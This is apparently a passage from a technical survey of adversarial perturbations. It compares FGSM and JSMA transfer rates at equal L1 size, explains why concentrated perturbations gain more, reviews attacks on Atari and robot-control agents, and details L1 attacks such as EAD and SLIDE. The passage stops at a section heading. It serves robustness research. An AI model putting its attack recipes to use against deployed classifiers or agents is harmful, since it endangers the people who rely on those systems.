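Papernot and colleagues first altered JSMA so that it continued until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. The original attack stops as soon as the model it is attacking outputs the wrong class, which leaves the image only just over the boundary between two classes. A different model, with a slightly different boundary, may still classify that image correctly. With 7.14% of pixels changed, the altered attack already fooled the substitutes nearly every time, but the target misclassified only 14.70% of the images on average. With 28.57% changed, that average rose to 55.53%.

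Papernot and colleagues compared the attacks at a mean L1 size of 0.4, using FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and JSMA changing 40% of the pixels by 1. FGSM's transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across the nine substitutes. For JSMA's transfer rates, they refer readers to a graph.

The table lists the transfer rates reported as numbers, in order of nominal size. The sizes and the 59.7% average are calculated from the reported values.

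| Nominal mean L1 size | Attack | Substitutes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.071 | JSMA, 7.14% of pixels changed by 1 | average of all architectures | 14.70% |
| 0.25 | FGSM, all pixels changed by 0.25 | same architecture as the target | 22.35% |
| 0.286 | JSMA, 28.57% of pixels changed by 1 | average of all architectures | 55.53% |
| 0.4 | FGSM, all pixels changed by 0.4 | nine architectures | 43.48% to 75.74%, average 59.7% |
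| 0.5 | FGSM, all pixels changed by 0.5 | same architecture as the target | 85.22% |

Papernot and colleagues judged the two attacks comparable at equal L1 size, with FGSM transferring better from some substitutes and JSMA from others. In both the first and published versions of the paper, they concluded that the choice should depend on which kind of change is acceptable: a small change to all features or a large change to some. In the first version, they also reported that FGSM needs less computation, which would favour it whenever both kinds of change are acceptable.

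### Whether the attacks really tied

The paper's formula for the L1 size uses L0, which the text defines as the number of changed features, but the calculation uses the share of features changed. This mismatch could mislead someone who reuses the formula, but it does not affect the results, because Papernot and colleagues used the share for both attacks.

At a nominal size of 0.286, JSMA was probably well ahead of FGSM rather than tied with it. JSMA averaged 55.53% at that size in the table. At 0.25, FGSM reached at most 22.35%, using the substitute with the target's own architecture. A straight line between that substitute's rates at 0.25 and 0.4 gives a rough estimate of 35% at 0.286. To match JSMA, FGSM's rate would have had to rise by more than 30 points between 0.25 and 0.286.

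JSMA is ahead at equal nominal size, but clipping could put FGSM ahead at equal realised size. On digit images, clipping can remove nearly half of a dense perturbation like FGSM's, but much less of one that mainly brightens black pixels. If it does, FGSM at a nominal size of 0.4 would have a realised mean L1 size of little more than 0.2. Interpolating between JSMA's two averages gives a transfer rate of about 39% at a size of 0.2, compared with FGSM's average of 59.7%.

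Small errors in size matter because FGSM's transfer rate rises steeply with $\epsilon$. Between $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the rate from the best substitute rose by about 3.6 percentage points for every 0.01 added. A comparison at equal L1 size therefore requires the finished perturbations to match closely in size, and the formula in the paper doesn't ensure this.

There is also some doubt about FGSM's rate at 0.4. The paper's table of results gives rates between 43.48% and 65.95% for all substitutes except the one with the target's architecture. But in discussing a graph of the same set of architectures, Papernot and colleagues write that the rates level off between 72.24% and 80.21%, and that raising $\epsilon$ above 0.4 brings little improvement. Either some substitutes improved a great deal above 0.4, or the rates at 0.4 were higher than the table shows. The discrepancy is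 at least 6 points for each of these substitutes and more than 28 for the weakest, which is enough to change which attack looks better.

### What the nine substitutes can show

Papernot and colleagues did not report a paired test, which would compare the two attacks' rates on each substitute, or say how many substitutes each attack did better on. Nine substitutes would be a small sample in any case. If the two attacks were equally good and each substitute were an independent trial, one attack or the other would still come out ahead on at least seven of the nine about 18% of the time.

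The substitutes were not independent either, because they all started from the same 150 images and imitated the same target. A paired comparison of individual images would be more informative. For each substitute, a tester could count the images on which only FGSM succeeded and those on which only JSMA did.

Transfer rates varied much more between substitutes than they plausibly could between the attacks. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the three substitutes without convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) averaged 48%, while the five with such layers but a different architecture from the target's averaged 63%. Details of training also mattered. Using larger steps to generate new training images for one substitute lowered its transfer rate from 22.35% to 10.82% at $\epsilon = 0.25$, but by only about 3 points at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

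The choice of target may matter even more. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$ fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time, using a substitute with the same architecture as the best one in the later comparison. With the corresponding substitute, it fooled the local target only 75.74% of the time, even at $\epsilon = 0.4$. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image, misclassified 56.7% of the adversarial examples made with a change of 0.5, compared with 85.22% for the local neural network. The equal-L1 comparison used a single target, so it cannot show whether the two attacks would rank the same way on another.

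The attacks also had different goals. FGSM pushes the image away from its correct class in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. JSMA pushes it towards one chosen class, which is harder, but the transfer rate counts any misclassification. JSMA might have done better with a saliency score designed to cause any misclassification.

### How different the perturbations were

At a mean L1 size of 0.4, JSMA is no longer very sparse. It changes about 314 of the 784 pixels, only 2.5 times fewer than FGSM, which changes all of them. The largest change to a pixel is 1 for JSMA and 0.4 for FGSM, which is also a factor of 2.5.

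If JSMA changes each pixel by 1, this factor is always 1 divided by the mean L1 size, so the two attacks become more alike as the budget grows. The successful attacks in the 2015 paper changed about 32 pixels. An FGSM perturbation of the same L1 size would change all 784 pixels by about 0.04, with almost 25 times the effective support. The 2016 comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a few large changes compare with many tiny ones, because both of its perturbations were large and widespread. The changes in each totaled about 314 units of brightness, roughly three times the total brightness of an average MNIST digit.

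Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of concentration. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on 39.80% of the pixels and reduced the change per pixel from 1 to 0.7, the transfer rate fell by roughly half. They attributed the drop to the fixed share of pixels, which prevented the attack from compensating for the smaller changes by altering more pixels.

The reduced perturbation had a nominal mean L1 size of $0.398 \times 0.7 \approx 0.279$, close to the 0.286 of the run that changed 28.57% of the pixels by 1. That run had an average transfer rate of 55.53%. Even if every image had transferred at the full change of 1, half of that rate would be only 50%. So at nearly equal L1 size, changing 224 pixels by 1 transferred more often than changing 312 pixels by 0.7.

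This comparison is fairer than the one between FGSM and JSMA because the algorithm, the target and the set of substitutes are the same. Clipping should also reduce the changes only slightly in either version, since both mainly brighten dark pixels. The comparison still relies on an approximate factor of two and on nominal sizes, but it suggests that concentrating the change helped, at least for this attack on these images. The overall verdict of "comparable" obscures that difference.

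### Which pixels carry over to another model

A perturbation transfers only if the changes that mislead the substitute also mislead the target. Papernot and colleagues examined this for FGSM by comparing the signs of the two models' gradients on the 10,000 MNIST test images. If the signs were unrelated, FGSM would produce unrelated perturbations for the two models, and there would be little reason to expect its examples to transfer.

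A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the substitute's and target's signs were independent. Pairs of substitute and target scored between 61,403 and 88,813, while two random sets of signs scored 596. However, the score does not predict how well a substitute works, since the substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score.

The signs matched most often for pixels near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels that frequently matched. FGSM changes pixels at the edge as much as those in the centre, so part of its L1 size probably has little effect on the target. A sparse attack can leave such pixels out, but this helps only if the pixels with high saliency scores matter to the target as well as to the substitute. Papernot and colleagues did not test JSMA's selections in this way.

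### Whether acceptable changes should decide

The advice to choose an attack by which changes are acceptable applies even when the two attacks aren't equally effective. If an application limits how far any single feature can move, an attack that changes pixels from black to white is ruled out, however well it transfers. If an attacker can reach only 20 features, FGSM is no use. Papernot and colleagues point out that each attack gives direct control over one of these limits. FGSM's $\epsilon$ sets the size of each change, and JSMA's maximum share limits how many features change.

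A tie between the two attacks matters only when few large changes and many small ones are both acceptable. Even then, the evidence from 2016 is too weak to justify running one attack and assuming the other would give a similar result. It covers one target and one collection of small, nearly black-and-white images, and it measures only transfer. The ranking might differ for an attacker with full access to the model, since JSMA fooled the substitutes almost every time with perturbations that rarely transferred.

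The size chosen for the comparison was also probably too large for either perturbation to be acceptable. Papernot and colleagues advise against raising FGSM's $\epsilon$ above 0.4, the value used in the comparison, so that people will not notice the changes. For JSMA, 40% of the pixels is nearly three times the share above which people in their 2015 survey began to misread the digits much more often.

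## Why the same L1 budget has different effects when concentrated or spread

When a model's score is linear, an L1 budget changes the score most if all of it goes to the most influential feature. Spreading the budget evenly across features has less effect unless they all have the same influence. Neural networks are only roughly linear, and a single feature can change only by a limited amount, so the advantage of concentration is usually smaller in practice and sometimes disappears.

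### The gain from a fixed L1 budget

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a score $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$, such as a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If every change has the same sign as its weight and the attack uses its whole L1 budget $B$, the score rises by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|\,|\delta_i| = B \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\delta_i|}{B}\,|w_i|$$

The fractions $|\delta_i|/B$ add up to 1, so the gain is the budget $B$ times a weighted average of the absolute weights. The attacker chooses how much each feature counts in that average.

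Changing every feature by $B/n$ gives a gain of $B$ times the average absolute weight. Using the whole budget on one feature gives a gain of $B$ times that feature's absolute weight. Choosing the feature with the largest absolute weight is optimal, because no average can exceed the largest number in it.

How much concentration helps therefore depends on how unequal the weights are. If they are all the same size, concentrating the budget makes no difference. If only one feature has a nonzero weight, concentrating the budget on it has $n$ times the effect of spreading the budget evenly across all $n$ features. For weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest absolute weight is typically about four times the average with 784 features, and about six times with 150,528.

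### A worked example

Take five features with weights 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and an L1 budget of 1. The absolute weights average 1.6.

| How the attacker spends the budget | Changes to the five features | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| In proportion to the weights | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 2.69 |
| All on the most influential feature | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
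| As well as possible, with no change above 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| As well as possible, with no change above 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 1.875 |

Suppose the model errs once the score rises by 2. A perturbation spread evenly needs an L1 size of $2/1.6 = 1.25$, while a concentrated one needs only $2/4 = 0.5$.

A cap on the change to any single feature first rules out the attacks with the smallest L1 size. Under a cap of 0.4, changing the first feature can raise the score by only 1.6 of the 2 needed, so the smallest attack also changes the second by 0.2, for an L1 size of 0.6. Under a cap of 0.3, the smallest attack changes three features and has an L1 size of 0.8. Under a cap of 0.25, the only solution is to change all five features by the full 0.25, which raises the score by exactly 2 and has an L1 size of 1.25. Under any lower cap, no perturbation is enough, whatever its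 L1 size.

### The effect of a cap

With an L1 budget of $B$ and a cap of $c$ on each change, the best attack on a linear score changes the $B/c$ features with the largest absolute weights by $c$ each. If $B/c$ is not a whole number, the attack changes as many features as it can by $c$ and uses the remaining budget on the next one. If an attack instead changes a feature while one with a larger absolute weight is still below the cap, the attacker can move a small amount $t$ of change to the feature with the larger weight. This keeps the L1 size the same and raises the gain by $t$ times the difference between the two absolute weights. The attacker can repeat this until no such pair is left.

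The gain is then $B$ times the average absolute weight of the features that the attack changes. As the cap tightens, the attack must also change less influential features, so this average falls. When the cap reaches $B/n$, the attack must change every feature by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method. If the cap is below $B/n$, the attack cannot use the whole budget.

The valid range limits how far each feature can move, and the limit differs between features. If the first feature in the example starts at 0.9, an attacker can raise it by only 0.1. The best perturbation then adds 0.1 to the first feature and 0.9 to the second, if the second has room, and the gain falls from 4 to 2.2. Croce and Hein proved that, in general, the best perturbation starts with the features that have the largest gradient entries in absolute value and moves each as far as the range allows until the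 budget runs out.

Even quite a tight cap can reduce the attacker's gain only a little. The table gives approximate gains, calculated from the rule above, for a hypothetical linear CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 normally distributed weights and an attacker with the usual L1 budget of 12.

| Limit on the change to each feature | Features changed | Gain compared with even spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Valid range only | 24 | 3.7 times |
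| 32/255 | 96 | 3.1 times |
| 16/255 | 191 | 2.8 times |
| 4/255 | 765 | 2.1 times |
| 1/255 | 3,060 | 1.0 times |

A cap of 16/255 cuts the largest permitted change by 94% but the gain by only about a quarter, because when weights follow a bell curve, many are nearly as large as the top few. If a few features had far more influence than the rest, the same cap would reduce the gain more. An attack can also succeed with a smaller gain, as long as the score still crosses the boundary. This helps explain why Shirian and colleagues found that attacks on standard image classifiers kept most of their success under suitable caps.

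The attacker has to account for the cap while choosing the perturbation. In the five-feature example, clipping the concentrated perturbation to 0.5 afterwards reduces the gain to 2 and leaves half the budget unused. Moving that half to the second feature raises the gain to 3.

Shirian and colleagues point out that every perturbation that satisfies a tight cap also satisfies a looser one, so tightening the cap can never make the worst possible attack more damaging. If an experiment finds more successful attacks under a tighter cap, the search for perturbations must have worked better there.

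### The smallest change that crosses a linear boundary

The same weights give the smallest successful perturbation in each norm. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the amount by which the score must rise to reach the boundary. The smallest sizes are

$$\text{L1: } \frac{m}{\max_i |w_i|} \qquad \text{L2: } \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \qquad \text{L-infinity: } \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Each denominator is a norm of the weights, called the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. A p-norm and a q-norm are duals if $1/p + 1/q = 1$. L1 and L-infinity are therefore duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, derived a formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm and used it to fit linear classifiers.

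For the five-feature example with a margin of 2, the three smallest perturbations are:

| Norm to minimise | Changes to the five features | L1 size | L2 size | Peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.37, 0.19, 0.09, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| L-infinity | 0.25 each | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

All three perturbations reach the same boundary, but each is the smallest only in the norm it minimizes. Minimizing the peak change gives a perturbation with two and a half times the L1 size needed to reach the boundary, while minimizing the L1 size gives one with twice the peak change needed.

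With more than two classes, the choice of norm can also change which wrong class is closest. Suppose class A is 2 points behind the correct class and depends on one feature, with a weight of 4. Class B is also 2 points behind but depends equally on five features, each with a weight of 2. Reaching A takes an L1 size of 0.5 and reaching B takes 1, so a concentrated attack would end in A. Measured by peak change, B is closer, at 0.2 compared with 0.5 for A. Two untargeted attacks on the same image may therefore end in different classes.

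### Why tiny changes can still be enough

Dense attacks with invisible changes can work even if concentrating the changes uses an L1 budget better. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute their success to tiny changes adding up over many features, assuming that the largest change to any one feature is fixed.

At a fixed peak, the L1 size of a dense attack also grows with the number of features. The gain per unit of L1 size doesn't change if the average absolute weight stays the same. Extra features therefore help a dense attacker who is limited by the peak, but not one who is limited by the L1 size.

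Goodfellow and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel because a sensible classifier should not react to changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. A limit on the total change would not keep each change that small, since the whole total could be applied to one pixel.

### How curvature and saturation change the result

A neural network's input gradient has the same role as a linear model's weights, but it changes as the input moves. At equal L1 size, a concentrated perturbation moves the input farther in a straight line (L2 distance), so the gradient has more distance over which to change. For example, with an L1 size of 1, a change to one feature has an L2 size of 1, while an even change to 3,072 features has an L2 size of about 0.018.

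Suppose each feature in the worked example becomes less effective the further it moves, so that a change of $\delta_i$ gains $w_i\delta_i - 2\delta_i^2$. With a budget of 1, the concentrated attack now gains 2 instead of 4, and the even attack gains 1.2 instead of 1.6. Changing the first feature by 0.75 and the second by 0.25 gains 2.25, more than either. Features in real networks also interact, and a dense perturbation involves many more of these interactions, so curvature does not necessarily favour spreading.

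Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured the error of the linear prediction. They added a linear classifier to each of 42 pretrained vision networks and recorded 39,172 cases in which a network classified an image correctly. In each case, they took one step of L2 size 0.25 in the gradient direction and compared the actual fall in the correct class's lead with the fall predicted from the gradient. The actual fall was larger than predicted in only 2,741 cases, or 7%.

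A single step usually did less damage than predicted, but attacks that recomputed the gradient did further damage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues examined 600 perturbations from 10-step attacks and found that this extra damage came from moving away from the original gradient direction. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of images correctly after a 10-step attack but only 8.4% after a 200-step one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2 percentage points. These were L2 attacks, but the results suggest that the ranking of features at the original image is a good starting point for an L1 attacker, though it may not hold for the whole attack.

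*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks (2019)* tests the linear explanation more directly. An image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, which requires both images to lie on the same piece. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the original gradient is a useful guide, because a network's slope can stay similar from one piece to the next.

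Saturation is a more abrupt failure, in which some network units stop responding once their input passes a threshold, so pushing a feature further has no effect. If the first feature in the example stopped mattering after a change of 0.3, the concentrated attack would gain only 1.2. The even attack would do better, still gaining 1.6, because it changes that feature by only 0.2. The best perturbation would change the first feature by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, for a gain of 2.6. Goodfellow and colleagues note that designers try to keep units out of saturation to make networks easier to train, and that this also keeps the networks closer to linear.

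### Gradients from a substitute model

An attacker who computes gradients on a substitute model may get the sign of a feature's gradient wrong, or its rank by magnitude. Spreading the budget evenly depends only on the signs, but concentrating it also depends on ranking the right feature first.

If the substitute model has the right signs for the five-feature example but ranks the fifth feature first, the concentrated attack gains 0.5 on the target instead of 4, while the even attack still gains 1.6. If the substitute ranks the first feature correctly but gets its sign wrong, the concentrated attack lowers the target's score by 4, while the even attack leaves it unchanged. Spreading the budget therefore protects the attacker from a bad ranking and partly from wrong signs. But if both models rely on the same few features, concentration keeps its full advantage.

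Even a dense attack can lose much of its effect when it uses another network's gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the digits FGSM altered using that network's own gradients, but only 40.9% of those altered using gradients from a second network, which they had trained on adversarial examples. The attack lost no effect in the other direction, as the second network misclassified 17.9% of the examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% of those made with the first network's.

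Unreliable gradients also seem to weaken some attacks more than others. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization (2026)* compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by ordinary supervised learning and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. Under an L2 attack, which uses the full gradient values, accuracy fell to 5.00% for the supervised model and 55.77% for the reinforcement learning model. Under an L-infinity attack, which uses only the gradients' signs, accuracy fell to 13.35% and 15.76%, respectively. The attacks had different budgets, with the L2 attack allowed changes about four times as large in L2 terms. An L1 attack uses gradient values to rank features, so unreliable gradients may weaken it as well.

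### A test on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, compared the three norms on programs that play video games. Such a program, called an agent, uses a neural network, its policy, to choose each action from the screen image. They trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), then altered the images the agents received. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, credit Behzadan and Munir with a slightly earlier demonstration on DQN agents.

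Each input combined the last four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 features between 0 and 1. The attack treated the agent's preferred action as correct and took a single gradient step to make it less likely. DQN agents always pick the action with the highest estimated value, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. For the attack only, the researchers turned the estimated values into probabilities, which have a useful gradient.

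They derived the best step on a linear score for each norm and matched the budgets to a perturbation that changes all $d$ features by $\epsilon$:

| Version of FGSM | Budget | Step | Budget at $\epsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\epsilon$ | change every feature by $\epsilon$ | 0.001 |
| L2 | $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ | change features in proportion to the gradient | 0.168 |
| L1 | $\epsilon d$ | push the most influential features to black or white until the budget runs out | 28.2 |

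An attack with a peak change of only 0.001 has an L1 size of about 28 if it changes all 28,224 features by that amount. The L1 attacker could use the same total to turn 28 black pixels white, changing about 0.1% of the input.

For the same $\epsilon$, the L1 version reduced the agents' scores most. In one frame of Pong, its best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. With the L-infinity version, changes of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases, although they are only about a quarter of an 8-bit step and would be lost if the image were stored in 8 bits.

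The budgets made the L1 attack likely to do best. Every perturbation within the L-infinity budget also fits the L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget fits the L1 budget, so a perfect L1 attack could never do worse than the other two. The experiment's contribution was to show that a single linear step was enough to gain this advantage on these networks. The L1 and L-infinity attacks were also set to use the same total L1 change, so the comparison between them is fair by that measure.

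The researchers then computed perturbations on one policy and used them to attack another. Attacks generally became weaker, and weaker still if the two policies had been trained with different algorithms. The exception was the L1 attack, which for most games and algorithms worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access to the target policy.

A substitute policy that ranked the pixels badly would have produced the opposite result, so the policies probably agreed on which pixels mattered most. That is plausible in a game like Pong, where any competent policy has to follow the ball. The result may also be less impressive than it seems, because a fake ball changes what the picture shows and might mislead a human player too, whereas the invisible L-infinity changes exploit something specific to the network.

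The scores were averages over ten plays for each policy, with at most three policies for each combination of game and algorithm, so small differences between the attacks could be due to chance.

### Tests on newer agents

Later studies of agents seldom use the L1 norm. According to *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, researchers commonly use L-infinity for image inputs such as Atari frames and often prefer L2 for physical measurements such as position and speed. Several studies compare sparse changes with dense ones, but the two differ in L1 size.

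In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) concentrated their changes much more than the 2017 test did. They attacked four kinds of policy on six Atari games without access to the networks' internals. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input clearly lowered the performance of all four. For an input of 28,224 features, that would be about three features, with an L1 size of at most 3.

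In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested FGSM, the saliency map attack JSMA and the multi-step attack PGD on agents with far fewer inputs, such as the eight features in a simulated spacecraft landing task. They scored each agent by averaging its reward over several values of $\epsilon$ and dividing by its reward without an attack, so lower scores mean more damage. A DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM, 0.848 under PGD and 0.920 under JSMA.

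FGSM did 2.6 times as much damage as JSMA here, but it changed all eight features, while JSMA changes two at a time. If JSMA changed only two in total, FGSM's L1 size was four times as large, and JSMA did more damage per unit of L1. If JSMA changed other features in later rounds, this advantage shrinks or disappears. For an agent trained with SAC, a different algorithm, JSMA (0.802) did more damage than FGSM (0.967) even without adjusting for L1 size, though PGD (0.590) did the most. In the second task, highway driving, none of the three attacks had much effect.

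Two studies from 2025 examined robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)* compares changes to the whole image with changes to only the 10% of patches that the model weights most heavily. Both had a peak limit of 4/255, so the sparse version could use only about a tenth of the L1 size, yet it still disrupted the robots severely. This fits the linear account, in which a dense perturbation puts much of its L1 size into features with little influence.

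*When Alignment Fails (2025)* covers random noise as well as deliberate attacks. The robot failed 84.87% of the time on average with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and 48.46% with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random, mostly small amount. Concentration probably isn't the whole explanation, because the robot also failed 83.3% of the time with speckle noise, which usually alters almost every pixel in proportion to its brightness.

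## Attacks designed for an L1 budget

Neither FGSM nor JSMA searches for the most damaging perturbation of a given L1 size. FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel, and JSMA is designed to change few pixels. A tie between them at equal L1 size shows only how these two attacks compare, not how much damage is possible within that L1 budget.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tried to make a classifier of handwritten digits label each image as a randomly chosen wrong digit. FGSM succeeded on 42.5% of the images, with an average L1 size of 127. Their attack, which penalises L1 size directly, succeeded on every image with an average of 14. JSMA's successful perturbations had averaged at most about 32, though on a different network.

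Several attacks now search for perturbations that are small in L1 norm. EAD and FMN look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, while SLIDE, L1-APGD and the Frank-Wolfe attack try to maximize the model's loss within a fixed L1 budget. All five need the model's gradients.

### EAD: a penalty on L1 size

EAD stands for "elastic-net attack to deep neural networks". An elastic net is a statistical method that adds an L1 penalty and a squared L2 penalty to the quantity being minimised. The attack takes an image $x$ and a target class, and looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

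$$c\, f(x') + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

with every feature between 0 and 1. Here $f$ measures how far the target class's score is behind the highest other score, and it stops falling once the target class leads by a chosen margin. The weight $c$ sets how much misclassification counts against size, and $\beta$ sets how much the L1 size counts. With $\beta = 0$, this is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

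The L1 penalty makes the perturbation sparse because it grows at the same rate however small the change is. The squared penalty is almost zero for tiny changes, so it leaves thousands of them in place. Under the L1 penalty, a tiny change remains only if it improves the rest of the objective by more than $\beta$ per unit.

Each round of the attack has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on $f$ and the squared penalty. The second is a shrinkage step, which moves every feature's total change $d$ towards zero by $\beta$:

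$$d \;\to\; \begin{cases} d - \beta & \text{if } d > \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } |d| \le \beta \\ d + \beta & \text{if } d < -\beta \end{cases}$$

Suppose two features start at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used in their main tests. If the gradient step moves the first feature to 0.5008 and the second to 0.53, shrinkage returns the first to exactly 0.5 and reduces the second to 0.529. The attack then clips any value outside the valid range.

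The right $c$ differs from image to image. If it is too small, the image stays in its original class, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. EAD therefore tries nine values by binary search, with 1,000 rounds for each, which makes it slow. It returns the successful image, found in any round, whose perturbation has either the smallest L1 size (the L1 rule) or the smallest combined penalty (the elastic-net rule).

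The L1 penalty had little effect without the shrinkage step. Carlini and Wagner had kept pixels in range by rewriting the problem with a new variable, and Chen and colleagues tried adding the L1 penalty to that version. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 size on digits from 22.5 to only 22.3. With shrinkage, the same increase reduced it from 22.6 to 13.6 and raised the average peak change from 0.51 to 0.85, because the attack made fewer but larger changes.

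### EAD's results beside earlier attacks

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a random target class. They averaged the sizes over successful attacks only. The last column is a rough estimate of effective support, calculated here from the average L1 and L2 sizes.

| Attack | Success rate | L1 size | L2 size | Peak change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
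| One gradient step, L1 version | 48.8% | 52.0 | 1.48 | 0.152 | 1,200 |
| One gradient step, L2 version | 42.8% | 39.5 | 1.16 | 0.136 | 1,200 |
| FGSM | 52.3% | 127.8 | 2.37 | 0.047 | 2,900 |
| Ten gradient steps, L1 version | 100% | 17.5 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 1,200 |
| Ten gradient steps, L2 version | 100% | 17.1 | 0.49 | 0.054 | 1,200 |
| Ten FGSM steps | 100% | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 2,400 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 | 1,200 |
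| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.097 | 270 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.170 | 100 |

EAD's changes have the smallest L1 size, those of Carlini and Wagner's attack have the smallest L2 size, and those of repeated FGSM have the smallest peak.

The "L1 versions" of the gradient attacks are weak baselines. They move in the same direction as the L2 versions and differ only in how they set the step length, so they spread their changes over just as many features. They also took at most ten steps, compared with thousands for EAD. The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack is much fairer, since that attack had the same number of steps as EAD and the same objective apart from the L1 penalty. Adding the penalty cut the average L1 size of the changes by more than half on CIFAR-10 and from 232 to 41 on ImageNet.

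EAD's perturbations also transferred well. Chen and colleagues computed them on an undefended digit classifier and tested them on one protected by defensive distillation. EAD's best success rate was nearly 99%, compared with about 88% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks needed a large $\kappa$, the margin in $f$ by which the target class must lead, because images only just over the boundary rarely transferred. Chen and colleagues varied $\kappa$ but did not match the attacks' L1 sizes, so the result does not show that concentrated changes transfer better than spread-out changes of the same L1 size.

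### SLIDE: updating only the largest gradient entries

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack for the other norms. It takes a gradient step, projects the result back within the budget and repeats. Under the L1 norm, the step with the largest predicted gain changes a single feature, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 features, which makes progress slow.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, solved this by updating many features at once. Their attack, sparse L1 descent or SLIDE, needs an L1 budget, a number of steps, a step size and a percentile $q$. Each step works as follows:

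1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Ignore features that are already at 0 or 1 and would have to move out of range.
3. Keep the features whose gradient entries are at or above the $q$-th percentile in absolute value.
4. Change all of them by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, so that the changes add up to the step size.
5. Project the perturbation onto the L1 budget.

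With $q$ at 99%, each step changes about 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 features. Different steps can select different features, so the final perturbation may involve many more. The projection removes some of them by shrinking every change by the same amount, and setting any smaller change to zero, until the total fits the budget. This is the same operation as EAD's shrinkage, except that the budget determines how much to remove.

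SLIDE did about as well as EAD with less computation. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks had 66.6% accuracy against each attack at an L1 budget of about 7.8.

SLIDE's main weakness is its fixed percentile. Croce and Hein found that updating 1% of the features worked best on average on CIFAR-10, but the best percentage differed between classifiers. SLIDE is also one of the older attacks that project before they clip, so it can leave part of its budget unused.

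### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for optimising under constraints, needs no projection. At step $k$ it finds the permitted perturbation $s_k$ with the largest gain predicted by the gradient, then moves part of the way towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1 - \gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\, s_k$$

A weighted average of two perturbations within an L1 budget is also within the budget, so the attack never leaves the permitted set. If the L1 budget is the only limit, $s_k$ puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient entry. An attack that starts from the original image therefore changes at most one feature after one step and at most 50 after 50 steps.

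Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE, plain PGD and a Frank-Wolfe attack by Kang and colleagues for up to 1,000 steps each on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE reached a far higher loss than the other two. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack does worse because its step sizes shrink in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the step number. This schedule suits convex problems, where any local optimum is also global. A network's loss has many local optima, and large early steps followed by tiny ones can leave the attack stuck near a poor one.

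If they are right, the schedule is at fault and a different one might do better. SAIF, a later attack, also uses Frank-Wolfe. According to Shirian and colleagues, it jointly optimises a mask with a limited L1 size and a perturbation whose largest change is limited.

### L1-APGD: adapting the number of features

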